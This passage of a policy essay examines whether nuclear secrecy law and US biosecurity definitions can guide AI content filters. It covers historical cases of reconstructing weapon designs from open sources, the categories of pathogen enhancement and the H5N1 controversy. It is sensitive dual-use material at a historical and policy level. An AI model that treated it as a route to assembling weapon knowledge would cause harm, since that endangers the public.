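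Zhang and Henderson's reading nevertheless gives companies a reason to block too much. Companies could be sued for missing a secret, but they face no comparable legal risk for refusing needlessly. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and advise developers, including smaller companies without contacts in Washington, on testing. They also question whether restricting information is the right tool at all if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

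Mark and Scher, who work at two AI safety organizations, consider secrecy for research on AI itself. They see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying discoveries that could help someone build dangerous AI systems. But they think that no agency has the authority to classify such research and that Congress would have to pass a new law.

Using that law to stop a researcher from publishing would be what Mark and Scher call a "classic prior restraint," which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government could defend nuclear secrecy by pointing to what the bomb had already done. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. The presumption against prior restraint is well established, so this part of their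 analysis is better supported than their hope that a carefully drafted law could overcome it.

A law that copied the Act's wording would probably also cover too much. A definition beginning with "all data concerning" dangerous AI, or dangerous pathogens, would take in a great deal of ordinary teaching and research. In 1997 the Department of Energy's review group suggested a small amendment that would have avoided much of this problem for nuclear information. It would have redefined Restricted Data as "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning" the same subjects, so information would have become secret only after someone decided it should be. Congress has not adopted the change, but legislators drafting a law for another field could start from it.

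### Whether a filter has to inherit the excess

A developer can use a list of dangerous information that is narrower than the legal category, such as the risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic. This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection. The review group's 137 most sensitive topics also suggest that experts can identify a core within the larger category.

But if a filter works because cleared experts wrote a short list for it, its success depends on their judgment of danger and very little on the statute's definition. The law still helped indirectly, by giving the government a reason to employ such experts and a procedure for settling their disagreements. Biology could have experts and a procedure without making anything born secret. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a private list, like the secret guides behind it, leaves out something dangerous or includes something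 harmless.

Declassification offers limited help. Officials have released nearly everything about civilian energy production, but the boundary of what remains classified changed slowly in the 1990s. The department asked for its review in February 1995 and allowed 12 months, but the final report is dated January 1997. In August of that year, Meserve and colleagues found that other agencies had still not agreed to all of the proposals, and that officials would have to rewrite the guides before practice changed. A developer can update a filter in days, but only after the decision to declassify has been made.

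The review group also blamed timid officials, who hesitated to release information because they doubted they could legally make it secret again. The group therefore wanted the secretary to have that power. The current regulation grants a version of it, which may make officials more willing to declassify information.

Defenders of broad filters can also point out that a mistaken refusal does far less harm than a prosecution. A student can open a textbook if a chatbot refuses to answer, whereas a person who unlawfully discloses Restricted Data may face years in prison. This is plainly right for a single conversation, and Warren's disparity of risk seems to support it, since a refusal does little harm compared with the enormous harm of a nuclear explosion.

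The comparison leaves out probability. Let p be the amount by which an answer raises the chance of a disaster, H the harm of the disaster, and c the cost of refusing. Refusing is worthwhile if

p × H > c.

If the disaster were a billion times as bad as the refusal, refusing would make sense whenever answering raised the chance of disaster by more than one in a billion. Answering a request for detailed weapon designs could easily raise it by more than that. But answering a question about reactor physics may not raise it if the same information is in any university library, and then refusing isn't justified, however bad the disaster would be.

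The government has seldom taken publishers to court over Restricted Data, and when it sued *The Progressive*, the magazine had lawyers, a hearing within weeks and a judge who explained his reasons in writing. But even with a low error rate, a widely used filter could turn away thousands of people with legitimate questions, most of whom would have no comparable way to appeal. Refusals hamper legitimate work in biology too.

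There is little evidence of how often AI filters wrongly block nuclear research. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT for civilian nuclear research and ran into few technical limits. But they chose subjects with plenty of public information, such as an open-source program for simulating neutrons, and avoided export-controlled and other sensitive topics. Their experience suggests that filters allow mainstream nuclear engineering, but they didn't test the questions that a filter is most likely to get wrong.

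## Nuclear secrets that are already public

Refusing to answer a question achieves little if the person can easily find the answer elsewhere, so the value of a nuclear filter depends partly on how well the government has kept its secrets. The argument's fourth premise is that the protected information is not already public, but nuclear weapons information has been reaching the public since 1945. Officials have deliberately released some of it, which lifts the legal restriction. Outsiders have worked some out from open sources, and leaks and mistakes have exposed some, but that information remains legally restricted.

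### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the project that had built the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, before the bombings General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it. The Smyth Report described the secret laboratories and production sites and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction.

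Smyth wrote in the report's introduction that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without authorization risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, by the historian Wellerstein (2012), quotes both passages and traces the drafts through Smyth's letters to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In a comment on the essay, Stan Norris adds that the report set a baseline for what the thousands of people leaving the project could say, which they would not otherwise have known.

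The censors let Smyth keep the basic nuclear physics but removed the weapon engineering, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves thought the average scientist would find it extremely difficult to do the metallurgy and chemistry without materials that were unavailable outside the project. In effect, his test was whether outsiders could rediscover the information themselves. Smyth was "not entirely clear" how to apply this test, but it would suit a filter better than the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, because it depends on what a disclosure would add to what people can already learn.

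The cuts left a distorted picture. The published report has two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium production site, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the report "brilliantly misleading" because it credited physicists with solving a problem that had depended at least as much on chemists, metallurgists and engineers. Few readers noticed the distortion, and some even accused Smyth of endangering national security. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of Pennsylvania physicists who combined the report with prewar papers on fission to prepare seminars on subjects in which none of them was an expert. Their sources contained plenty of physics but almost nothing on plutonium chemistry.

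According to an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the "great disclosure" came from the bombing of Hiroshima. Scientists understood the basic principles before the war but did not know whether they could make a practical weapon. The bombing showed publicly that it was possible, and AI filtering cannot make that fact secret again.

Officials have since released far more than the Smyth Report contained. The Department of Energy publishes a list of its declassification decisions, and notes that a single decision can declassify all or part of many documents. Deliberate releases are the easiest case for a developer, because the government has formally stated that the information is no longer secret.

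### Working out a secret from open sources

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently completed their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire the bomb. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a private group that collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the project.

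The physicists could use only open literature and unclassified help, including the laboratory's computers for calculations. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. Livermore expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. James Frank, a veteran weapon designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang." Dobson understood this to mean an explosion roughly the size of Hiroshima's.

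This is strong evidence that the basic design was no longer much of a secret by the 1960s, since experienced weapon designers judged the result. But it doesn't show that anyone could have done it. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and placed the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The participants also reported finding "possible security leak[s]" in the open literature and at the laboratory, so they may have used information that the government hadn't meant to release. But they chose a more demanding design than they needed, partly because it interested them, and acknowledged that they could have finished a simpler one much sooner.

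They produced a design on paper but no fissile material, and an appendix to their report assumed that a country building the weapon would also have reactors, processing plants and several hundred employees. They also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, so their success does not extend to the kind of weapon at issue in the *Progressive* case.

The government gave the physicists security clearances at the start because anything they designed would be born secret. Decades later, reviewers at the Department of Energy withheld most of the design from the released reports. They also withheld the bibliography and every discussion of the publications the physicists had consulted, even though those publications were all public. That list of publications is about 60 years old, but it would still be very useful to a developer who wanted to know which public documents matter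 most.

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, made a similar attempt in 1976, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*. He needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and he set out to design an atomic bomb on paper to show that the government should guard plutonium more closely. Dyson agreed to advise him but refused to provide classified information. Phillips worked from textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies, and received an A.

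Accounts differ on what happened to Phillips's paper. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute. Time also describes public sources that became a top-secret document once Phillips had assembled them. Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* says Dyson took it out of circulation, though the classification and the withdrawal could both have happened.

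Phillips's good mark in a seminar is much weaker evidence that a design would work than the judgment of weapon designers. His paper still sounds more alarming than the work of Livermore's carefully chosen physicists, because he described himself as an average or even below-average student. The paper is better evidence of how easy it was to gather the material. Dyson was most disturbed by the opening part, in which Phillips explained how he had found his information, and said that the speed and ease of the search "gave me the shivers."

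### The Iraqi documents of 2006

In March 2006 the Bush administration opened a website for documents from the 48,000 boxes that US forces had seized in Iraq. Republicans in Congress hoped the public would find evidence of weapons programs that intelligence analysts had missed. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, had resisted creating the site. In September it began to post Iraqi accounts of nuclear research from before the 1991 Gulf War.

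There were roughly a dozen such documents, according to William Broad's *New York Times* report, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2006). Nuclear experts who had seen them thought they went beyond what was publicly available elsewhere. About two weeks before the site closed, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained, and officials quickly removed two documents (Broad, 2006, *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*). IAEA officials also protested privately to the American ambassador. The government closed the whole site on November 2, after the newspaper asked about the complaints. The earliest nuclear document known to have raised concern had been online for about seven weeks.

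Officials had reviewed the documents and approved their release, so this was not an ordinary leak in which an insider defied the rules. It is unclear how the nuclear papers got through, but an intelligence official had told Congress that the policy was to "be biased towards release if at all possible." In filtering terms, the reviewers had chosen to accept more false negatives to get fewer false positives. They could have known that these papers were sensitive, because some of them had gone to the United Nations Security Council in 2002 after editors, in consultation with the United States, had removed the sensitive parts.

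Experts disagreed about the harm. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist and former government arms scientist, thought much of the material was "undoubtedly secret restricted data." Ray Kidder, who had been the main witness for publication in the *Progressive* case, said some of it would help a country trying to develop nuclear weapons and should have stayed secret. A senior intelligence official thought the material could help Iran or another state making a serious effort, but probably not terrorists or poorly equipped states.

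Aftergood (2006), in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, was more skeptical. He pointed out that people had been announcing the loss of the bomb's secret for decades, starting with the Smyth Report, and that the basics had long been public. He also thought one diplomat had grossly exaggerated the papers' usefulness by calling them a "cookbook."

Aftergood is persuasive about the basics, and the Nth Country Experiment supports him. But he accepted that some nuclear weapons secrets remain, and he argues in general terms without examining the documents. Kidder's view deserves particular weight because he had access to classified work and had opposed secrecy in the best-known dispute about it. The fourth premise therefore seems to hold for a core of detailed engineering knowledge, but much less well for the principles of a simple weapon.

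### Why the legal label survives publication

If Zimmerman was right, the Iraqi papers were still Restricted Data while anyone could download them. The intelligence officials who cleared them had no power to declassify nuclear information, because that decision belongs to the Department of Energy. Posting the papers online did not declassify them either. Under the federal regulation *10 CFR 1045.60* (2018), if a disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible," the responsible director considers whether to declassify the information, but may decide against it.

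Officials have a sensible reason to keep information classified after it leaks. Suppose five conflicting accounts of a secret are in circulation and one is correct. If officials declassified the information as soon as the correct account appeared, they would tell every reader which one to believe. They preserve some uncertainty by keeping it classified and refusing to comment.

However, a fact's classification does not show how secret it still is. Classification is all-or-nothing, but secrecy fades gradually as more people obtain copies and learn to recognize the accurate ones. A widely known fact may stay classified for decades, even though keeping it out of a chatbot would protect almost nothing.

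This is especially awkward for training-data filtering, because developers collect text from the internet, where sensitive material often has no marking. An Iraqi report to weapons inspectors would not have carried an American secrecy stamp, and neither would a magazine article or a student's paper. Documents that the government has declassified often still show their old stamps. A filter that searched for the words "Restricted Data" would remove many harmless historical records and many regulations, while missing some of the text that matters most. Developers therefore have to filter by content, but the official rule against commenting on public texts makes correct labels hard to get.

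Public text also does not always stay public. Aftergood recalls that officials withdrew many thousands of declassified documents after an earlier story by Broad in January 2002. A developer whose training data includes an old copy of a website may therefore have text that is no longer easy to find. This is one of the better arguments for filtering training data, because a model that had learned the withdrawn text could become the most convenient remaining source.

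### The "nothing to filter" dilemma

The fourth premise's odd consequence for training data is part of a wider dilemma about nuclear filters. If the government has kept a secret, the data seems to contain nothing to filter, and if the secret is public, filtering it seems pointless.

Suppose that a person has a chance u of obtaining a correct and usable answer without a particular model, and a chance v with the unfiltered model. Then even a perfect filter can reduce the person's chance of success by only

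v − u.

The first half of the dilemma assumes that v is zero because the model was never trained on the secret. The second assumes that v equals u because the secret is public. A filter is useful if some cases fit neither assumption.

The first assumption is doubtful because the Livermore physicists worked out a secret they had never seen. A sufficiently capable model might do the same. A conversation filter could block its answer however the model reached it, but filtering the training data would help much less. The physicists credited the large scientific literature on reactors, nuclear physics and related subjects published since 1945, and a developer could not remove all of that without making the model useless for much of physics and engineering.

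The usual reply to the second half is that public information may still be hard to use. It may be scattered, wrong or difficult to understand, and a model might help with each problem.

#### Collecting scattered facts

There is good evidence that skilled people can assemble sensitive knowledge from open sources, and that doing so takes time. The Livermore team spent three person-years on its design, so a tool that cut this to weeks would matter even if every source were public.

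There is much less evidence that language models provide this help with weapons. The Fast Company essay asserts that models can do what Phillips did, faster and on a larger scale, but it bases this on their general abilities, not on a test of weapon design. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and a Vienna research center held workshops with nuclear security experts, who said that one way AI could "theoretically" weaken existing protections is by rapidly combining public data. They also noted that openness about civilian nuclear facilities may have been less risky when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand.

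Those workshops covered the theft of nuclear material and attacks on facilities. The organizers left out weapon design because they could make little progress on it without highly classified information. The Forum describes even the narrower findings as preliminary. So it is well established that people can gather the facts, and plausible that models speed this up, but the size of the effect on nuclear weapons is not publicly known.

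#### Correcting public errors

The Smyth Report, an official and widely read account, misled readers by omission for decades. Public sources also contradict one another, and someone who cannot tell which is right may waste years on a mistake. The intelligence official who examined the Iraqi papers said they showed "where the Iraqis failed and how to get around the failures." Knowing which approaches fail can evidently be valuable.

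A model that could reliably identify which public account is correct would partly undo the official policy of refusing to comment. Whether any model can do this is conjecture. It could check whether claims are consistent with known physics, but it might also repeat the most popular error, because its training data contains errors too. Users who doubted its answer would have no authority to consult, and a confident wrong answer could delay them.

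#### Explaining what is hard to write down

Frank told officials in the 1960s that many people had imagined the bomb as a secret that would fit on "a few pieces of paper." He thought transferring knowledge and understanding was much harder. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for practical skill that people learn by doing and often cannot fully describe.

Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI may lower this barrier by guiding less experienced staff through difficult work. They note that models had matched undergraduates on some standardized tests by 2023 and were showing more specialized scientific skills by 2025. In their worst case, AI systems might rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

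To analyze how this might change the spread of nuclear weapons, they compare a country's ability to hide a weapons program, P, with the ability of others to detect it, D. Their index at time t is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t).

P minus D starts at −30, because they set P at 20 and D at 50 to reflect the current advantage of detection. In their simulations, AI makes P grow quickly and then level off, while D rises in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. If P overtakes D, a country is more likely to succeed in secret.

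The simulations show what would follow if AI improved concealment this quickly, but they don't measure whether it does. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the index is not a forecast and that relatively little systematic research exists on language models and the spread of nuclear weapons. They also discuss Montgomery's more optimistic view that states may struggle to absorb new technologies, as complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions have held back nuclear programs before. They answer that commercial AI is so common that states will already have people who can use it. States may have people who can use the software, but those people won't necessarily have experience with the work it describes.

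#### Deterring weaker actors

Filtering public information could still be worthwhile if the extra effort led people who lacked time or expertise to give up or make mistakes. A filter would barely affect a government with its own physicists, which could manage without a chatbot. This reasoning is plausible, and the resources the Livermore team needed give it some indirect support.

But the people a filter hinders most may also be the least able to use the information it blocks. The intelligence official's remark about the road map suggests this, and so does Selden's later view that a terrorist group could build a weapon only if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Deterrence matters only if some groups can use the information but can't find it, and nobody has shown publicly how many such groups exist.

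A rival model without a filter would also reduce the benefit of filtering, because u includes every alternative source. If a person can get the same help from an open-weight model, one company's filter delays that person by only a few minutes. The same is true of filtering training data if the person can find a document and paste it into the conversation. The Frontier Model Forum calls the effectiveness of filtering training data "an open research question."

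The dilemma therefore weakens the argument that secrecy makes nuclear filters easier, but the filters can still be useful. A conversation filter can help when a model combines or explains public facts, but the developer then has to identify dangerous answers whether or not the facts in them are secret. Anthropic and the NNSA accordingly built their filter to separate "concerning" nuclear conversations from benign ones, rather than secret information from public information.

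In biology, most of the material was never secret, so a developer mainly has to show that a model adds something to the published literature. There are exceptions. Aftergood recalls a story by Broad which reported that the US government was still selling declassified documents on producing biological weapons in early 2002. But for most dangerous biology, no government holds a secret original that anyone could compare with the public version.

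## How biology marks out dangerous knowledge

Biology has no law like the Atomic Energy Act, but it has many definitions of what is dangerous. American officials and their advisers have listed dangerous organisms, experiments and combinations of the two, and in 2026 a group of researchers proposed sorting dangerous data as well. The argument's fifth premise is that biology lacks the nuclear field's advantages. Whether that is true depends largely on whether a developer could use any of these definitions to specify what a filter should catch.

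### Why biology has no Restricted Data

President Reagan made openness the default for federally funded "fundamental research" in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The term covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the products of such research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Where national security requires control, the government has to classify the research, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189)*. Universities still rely on the directive. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) cites it to explain why such research should be free of certain export restrictions.

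A biologist's finding is therefore open until an official classifies it, the opposite of the "born secret" doctrine. Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary government secrets, also limits what officials can classify. It covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, so officials normally can't classify a privately funded virologist's discovery.

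*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the directive relieved academics. But it noted that classification was only the "primary" mechanism of control, which leaves room for others, and warned of a loophole in the text.

Congress could override the directive if medicine could be cleanly separated from weapons work, but any simple rule would class much ordinary medical research as weapons work. Vaccine makers breed strains of virus that grow unusually well, and researchers adapt viruses to infect mice so they can test treatments. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the White House's 2017 guidance on enhanced pathogens exempted vaccine production and disease surveillance.

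Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gives another example in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Scientists could design COVID-19 vaccines quickly because earlier research on the original SARS virus had shown which viral protein mattered most. The same knowledge could help someone trying to make a virus worse.

### From organisms to experiments

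The select agent list names organisms and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, and described the program behind the list as a partial exception. The program's rules are legally binding, but they cover only possessing, using and transferring the agents, so a scientist needs government approval to keep a listed bacterium but not to write about it.

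An organism's name is a poor guide to whether a text is dangerous. A filter that blocked every listed name would refuse a farmer's question about anthrax in cattle but allow a dangerous question about a virus too new to be listed. The American Society for Microbiology screened manuscripts mainly by checking for select agents, and its results give some idea of how many false positives to expect.

In 2004, a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink sorted research by activity. Its report, usually called the Fink report, described seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss before anyone performs them or publishes them in full. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, increase its virulence, help it spread, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

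This is closer to what a filter needs, since it would allow the farmer's question and block the one about the new virus. But the committee's headings also cover a lot of routine medical research. For example, a hospital microbiologist who asks how a strain became resistant to treatment is usually trying to cure a patient.

In March 2012 the US government combined the two approaches in its first policy on "dual-use research of concern." As Epstein explains, the policy covered federally funded work with any of 15 listed agents if scientists could reasonably anticipate any of seven effects. Officials then judged whether the project met a general definition of dangerous research and weighed its risks against its benefits. The policy applied only to unclassified research, because the results of classified research were already controlled.

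A filter built this way would flag a text only if it matched both lists. It would raise at most as many false alarms as a filter that used only one of the lists, but it would miss at least as many dangerous texts.

A list of 15 agents also leaves out anything new. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, recommended that reviewers ask whether scientists could reasonably expect an experiment to create a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Epstein considers this a significant advance because, for the first time, the definition was based on risk rather than a list.

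The new approach did not work well in practice. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a version of it in December 2017 and reviewed four projects in the following seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein still concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of the research it should have covered. Either problem would make it harder for a developer to get consistent labels.

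Senior officials also disagreed about the vocabulary. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed one of its institutes, denied it. In Epstein's account, Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant only research that required the special review.

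### The policy in force in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) used both methods. One category combined a longer list of agents, including every select agent, with nine experimental outcomes. A stricter category had no list and covered work that might produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Under the policy, an outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood," even without high confidence.

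This policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and directed officials to revise or replace the policy. More than 14 months later, on July 20, the White House approved the resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), and released it on July 28 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

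The new policy drops the list of agents. "Dangerous gain-of-function research" can involve almost any microbe or toxin that harms living things, if the work meets two tests. It must aim for, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," which can include the release of hazardous information. The government will not fund research that meets both tests. If a project only has the potential to meet them, the government may fund it after an independent review.

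Researchers first judge their own proposals and attest to the result in writing. A committee at their institution assesses the risks, the funding agency checks the attestation, and a new national review body makes a recommendation within 90 days if practicable. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which researchers reported no concern. This is the closest biology has come to the Department of Energy's Office of Classification. But the review body advises on funding requests, so an AI company cannot ask it to rule on a disputed paragraph.

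ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the health department's preparedness office, states that "a single, clear standard" replaces several subjective ones, but the text does not support this. It drops the phrase "reasonably anticipated" but defines "has the potential" in almost the same words, including "non-trivial likelihood." It also does not define the "substantial risk" that separates prohibited research from research that can go ahead after review.

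Scientists have also complained that the policy is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

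The policy does not restrict most of what a filter examines. ASPR says it does not intend to impede publication, although the policy suggests that journals consider extra review for some manuscripts. The policy also permits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organization of concern is involved. It applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

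The policy binds only researchers and institutions that take federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop everyone else. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they issue it and the reviews are in place.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why some influenza strains spread more easily than others. Whether the select agent list covers the question depends on the strain. The Fink committee's headings might cover it because it concerns transmissibility. The 2026 policy would not apply, because the student is not proposing an experiment. A filter has to separate answers that would help someone cause harm from those that would not, and none of these definitions was written for that purpose.

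### The H5N1 papers

Experts can disagree sharply about which work is dangerous, as they did in 2011 and 2012 over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Developers therefore can't rely on expert judgment to make up for loose definitions.

H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for humans. They submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 NSABB voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. NIH (2012), which had funded the research, explained the following month that the board was concerned the details could help someone repeat the experiments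 in order to do harm.

The board reversed itself in March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

In their second review, the experts read manuscripts that both authors had clarified and revised after a World Health Organization meeting in February. They also considered unpublished data on the virus's spread and security information from a classified briefing. The papers now looked less dangerous to the majority, and also more useful, because knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

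The split over Fouchier's paper is harder to dismiss, because all 18 voting members judged the same revised manuscript. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the altered viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling." The members disagreed about what the experiment had produced as well as how much risk to accept.

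Had a developer asked two of the 18 members, chosen at random, to label the paper for an AI classifier, the chance that they agreed would have been

(66 + 15) / 153 ≈ 53%.

Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 agree, made up of 66 pairs within the majority and 15 within the minority. The paper was an exceptionally hard case, and virologists would surely agree more often about ordinary work. But a filter also needs labels for hard cases, and training won't make an AI classifier consistent if the people who label its examples contradict each other.

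Nuclear experts can disagree just as sharply, as Bethe and Kidder did over Morland's article, but the Department of Energy can then settle what counts as secret. Epstein notes that NSABB had no legal authority over the H5N1 papers. NIH accepted the board's advice in April 2012, but the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised manuscript, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012).

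Both sides of the board saw a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate use for them, as an alternative to full publication or secrecy.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The five-tier proposal for new pathogen data, from February 2026, is a system of this kind. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, presented it in *Science*, and the longer paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives the details. They were partly responding to experiments in which models trained without certain viral data performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort data by what an AI model could learn from it:

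- BDL-0 contains everything outside the other levels and stays open.
- BDL-1 covers the general patterns of genomes and proteins in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Users would need managed access, such as a registered account.
- BDL-2 concerns virus families likely to be capable of causing pandemics in animals. The relevant properties are crossing from animals to humans, survival in the environment, host range, the susceptibility of hosts, and evasion of detection. Users would have to verify their identity.
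- BDL-3 concerns virus families likely to infect humans. The relevant properties are transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion, and resistance to medical countermeasures. Users would need approval for their particular project.
- BDL-4 concerns variants from families likely to cause human pandemics, if the variants spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains. Users would have to pass screening in advance.

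Each level adds controls to those of the level below, as *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes. At the top two levels, researchers would use a "trusted research environment," where they send their code to the data and take away only results that pass a check. England's OpenSAFELY system already lets researchers analyze health records this way.

The properties come from older lists of dangerous experiments, but the restricted levels cover only viruses. The bacterium that causes anthrax is a select agent, yet data about it would stay open at BDL-0. Restricting only virus data makes sense for a proposal concerned mainly with pandemics, but a filter against biological weapons has to cover bacteria and toxins too.

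Sorting data by what a model could learn from it is also harder than sorting it by pathogen. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses this challenge. Anyone can look up a virus on a list, but predicting what a model will learn from a dataset takes experiments, and the answer may change as models improve.

Under the proposal, scientists would assign a level before they began to collect data. A committee would review their choice by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal to an independent body. The proposal is closer to Restricted Data than earlier biological policies were, because a label could apply before the data existed and the rules would also cover privately funded research. But legitimate researchers would keep their access, and the rules would be public.

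Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses for further testing. They assume that a model's abilities are closely related to the content of its training data, and that the most important data links a virus's genes to its behavior. They acknowledge that several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If models can generalize from large amounts of sequence data, which mostly falls under BDL-1, the levels will need revision. The proposal also does not cover existing data, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

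According to the abstract of the *Science* paper, more than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier appeal for controls on access to data. The framework was developed from that appeal, which followed a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the original Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* instead reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself.

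The restrictions are also meant to be narrow. Pannu's interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution suggested that 99% of biological data would stay open. She called this "a pretty good guess," but added that nobody tracks such datasets comprehensively. She thought the two highest levels might affect a few dozen laboratories at most.

The levels would be of limited use for chatbots. Pannu told Axios that the concern was models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude. A label on a table of laboratory measurements does not determine how a conversation filter should treat a paragraph about the same virus. The levels could help developers of biological models more directly. Some of them have been guessing which data to leave out because they lack expert guidance on what is risky.

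### The early COVID-19 response

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak." *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, tests this exemption against the events of early 2020.

Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories in many countries were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Vaccine designers were using their results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The post suggests that much of this data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, in which case an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak would become. The post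 praises the framework but argues that open data matters most when the case for restricting it is strongest.

Pannu's account of the same months suggests how the authors might answer. Designing the vaccine on a computer was fast, while clinical trials, regulatory approval and distribution took much longer, so a delay of a few days in sharing data might have made little difference. The genome alone would have been at BDL-1, which requires little more than a user account. Researchers with a good reason could also have obtained data at the higher levels while the panel deliberated.

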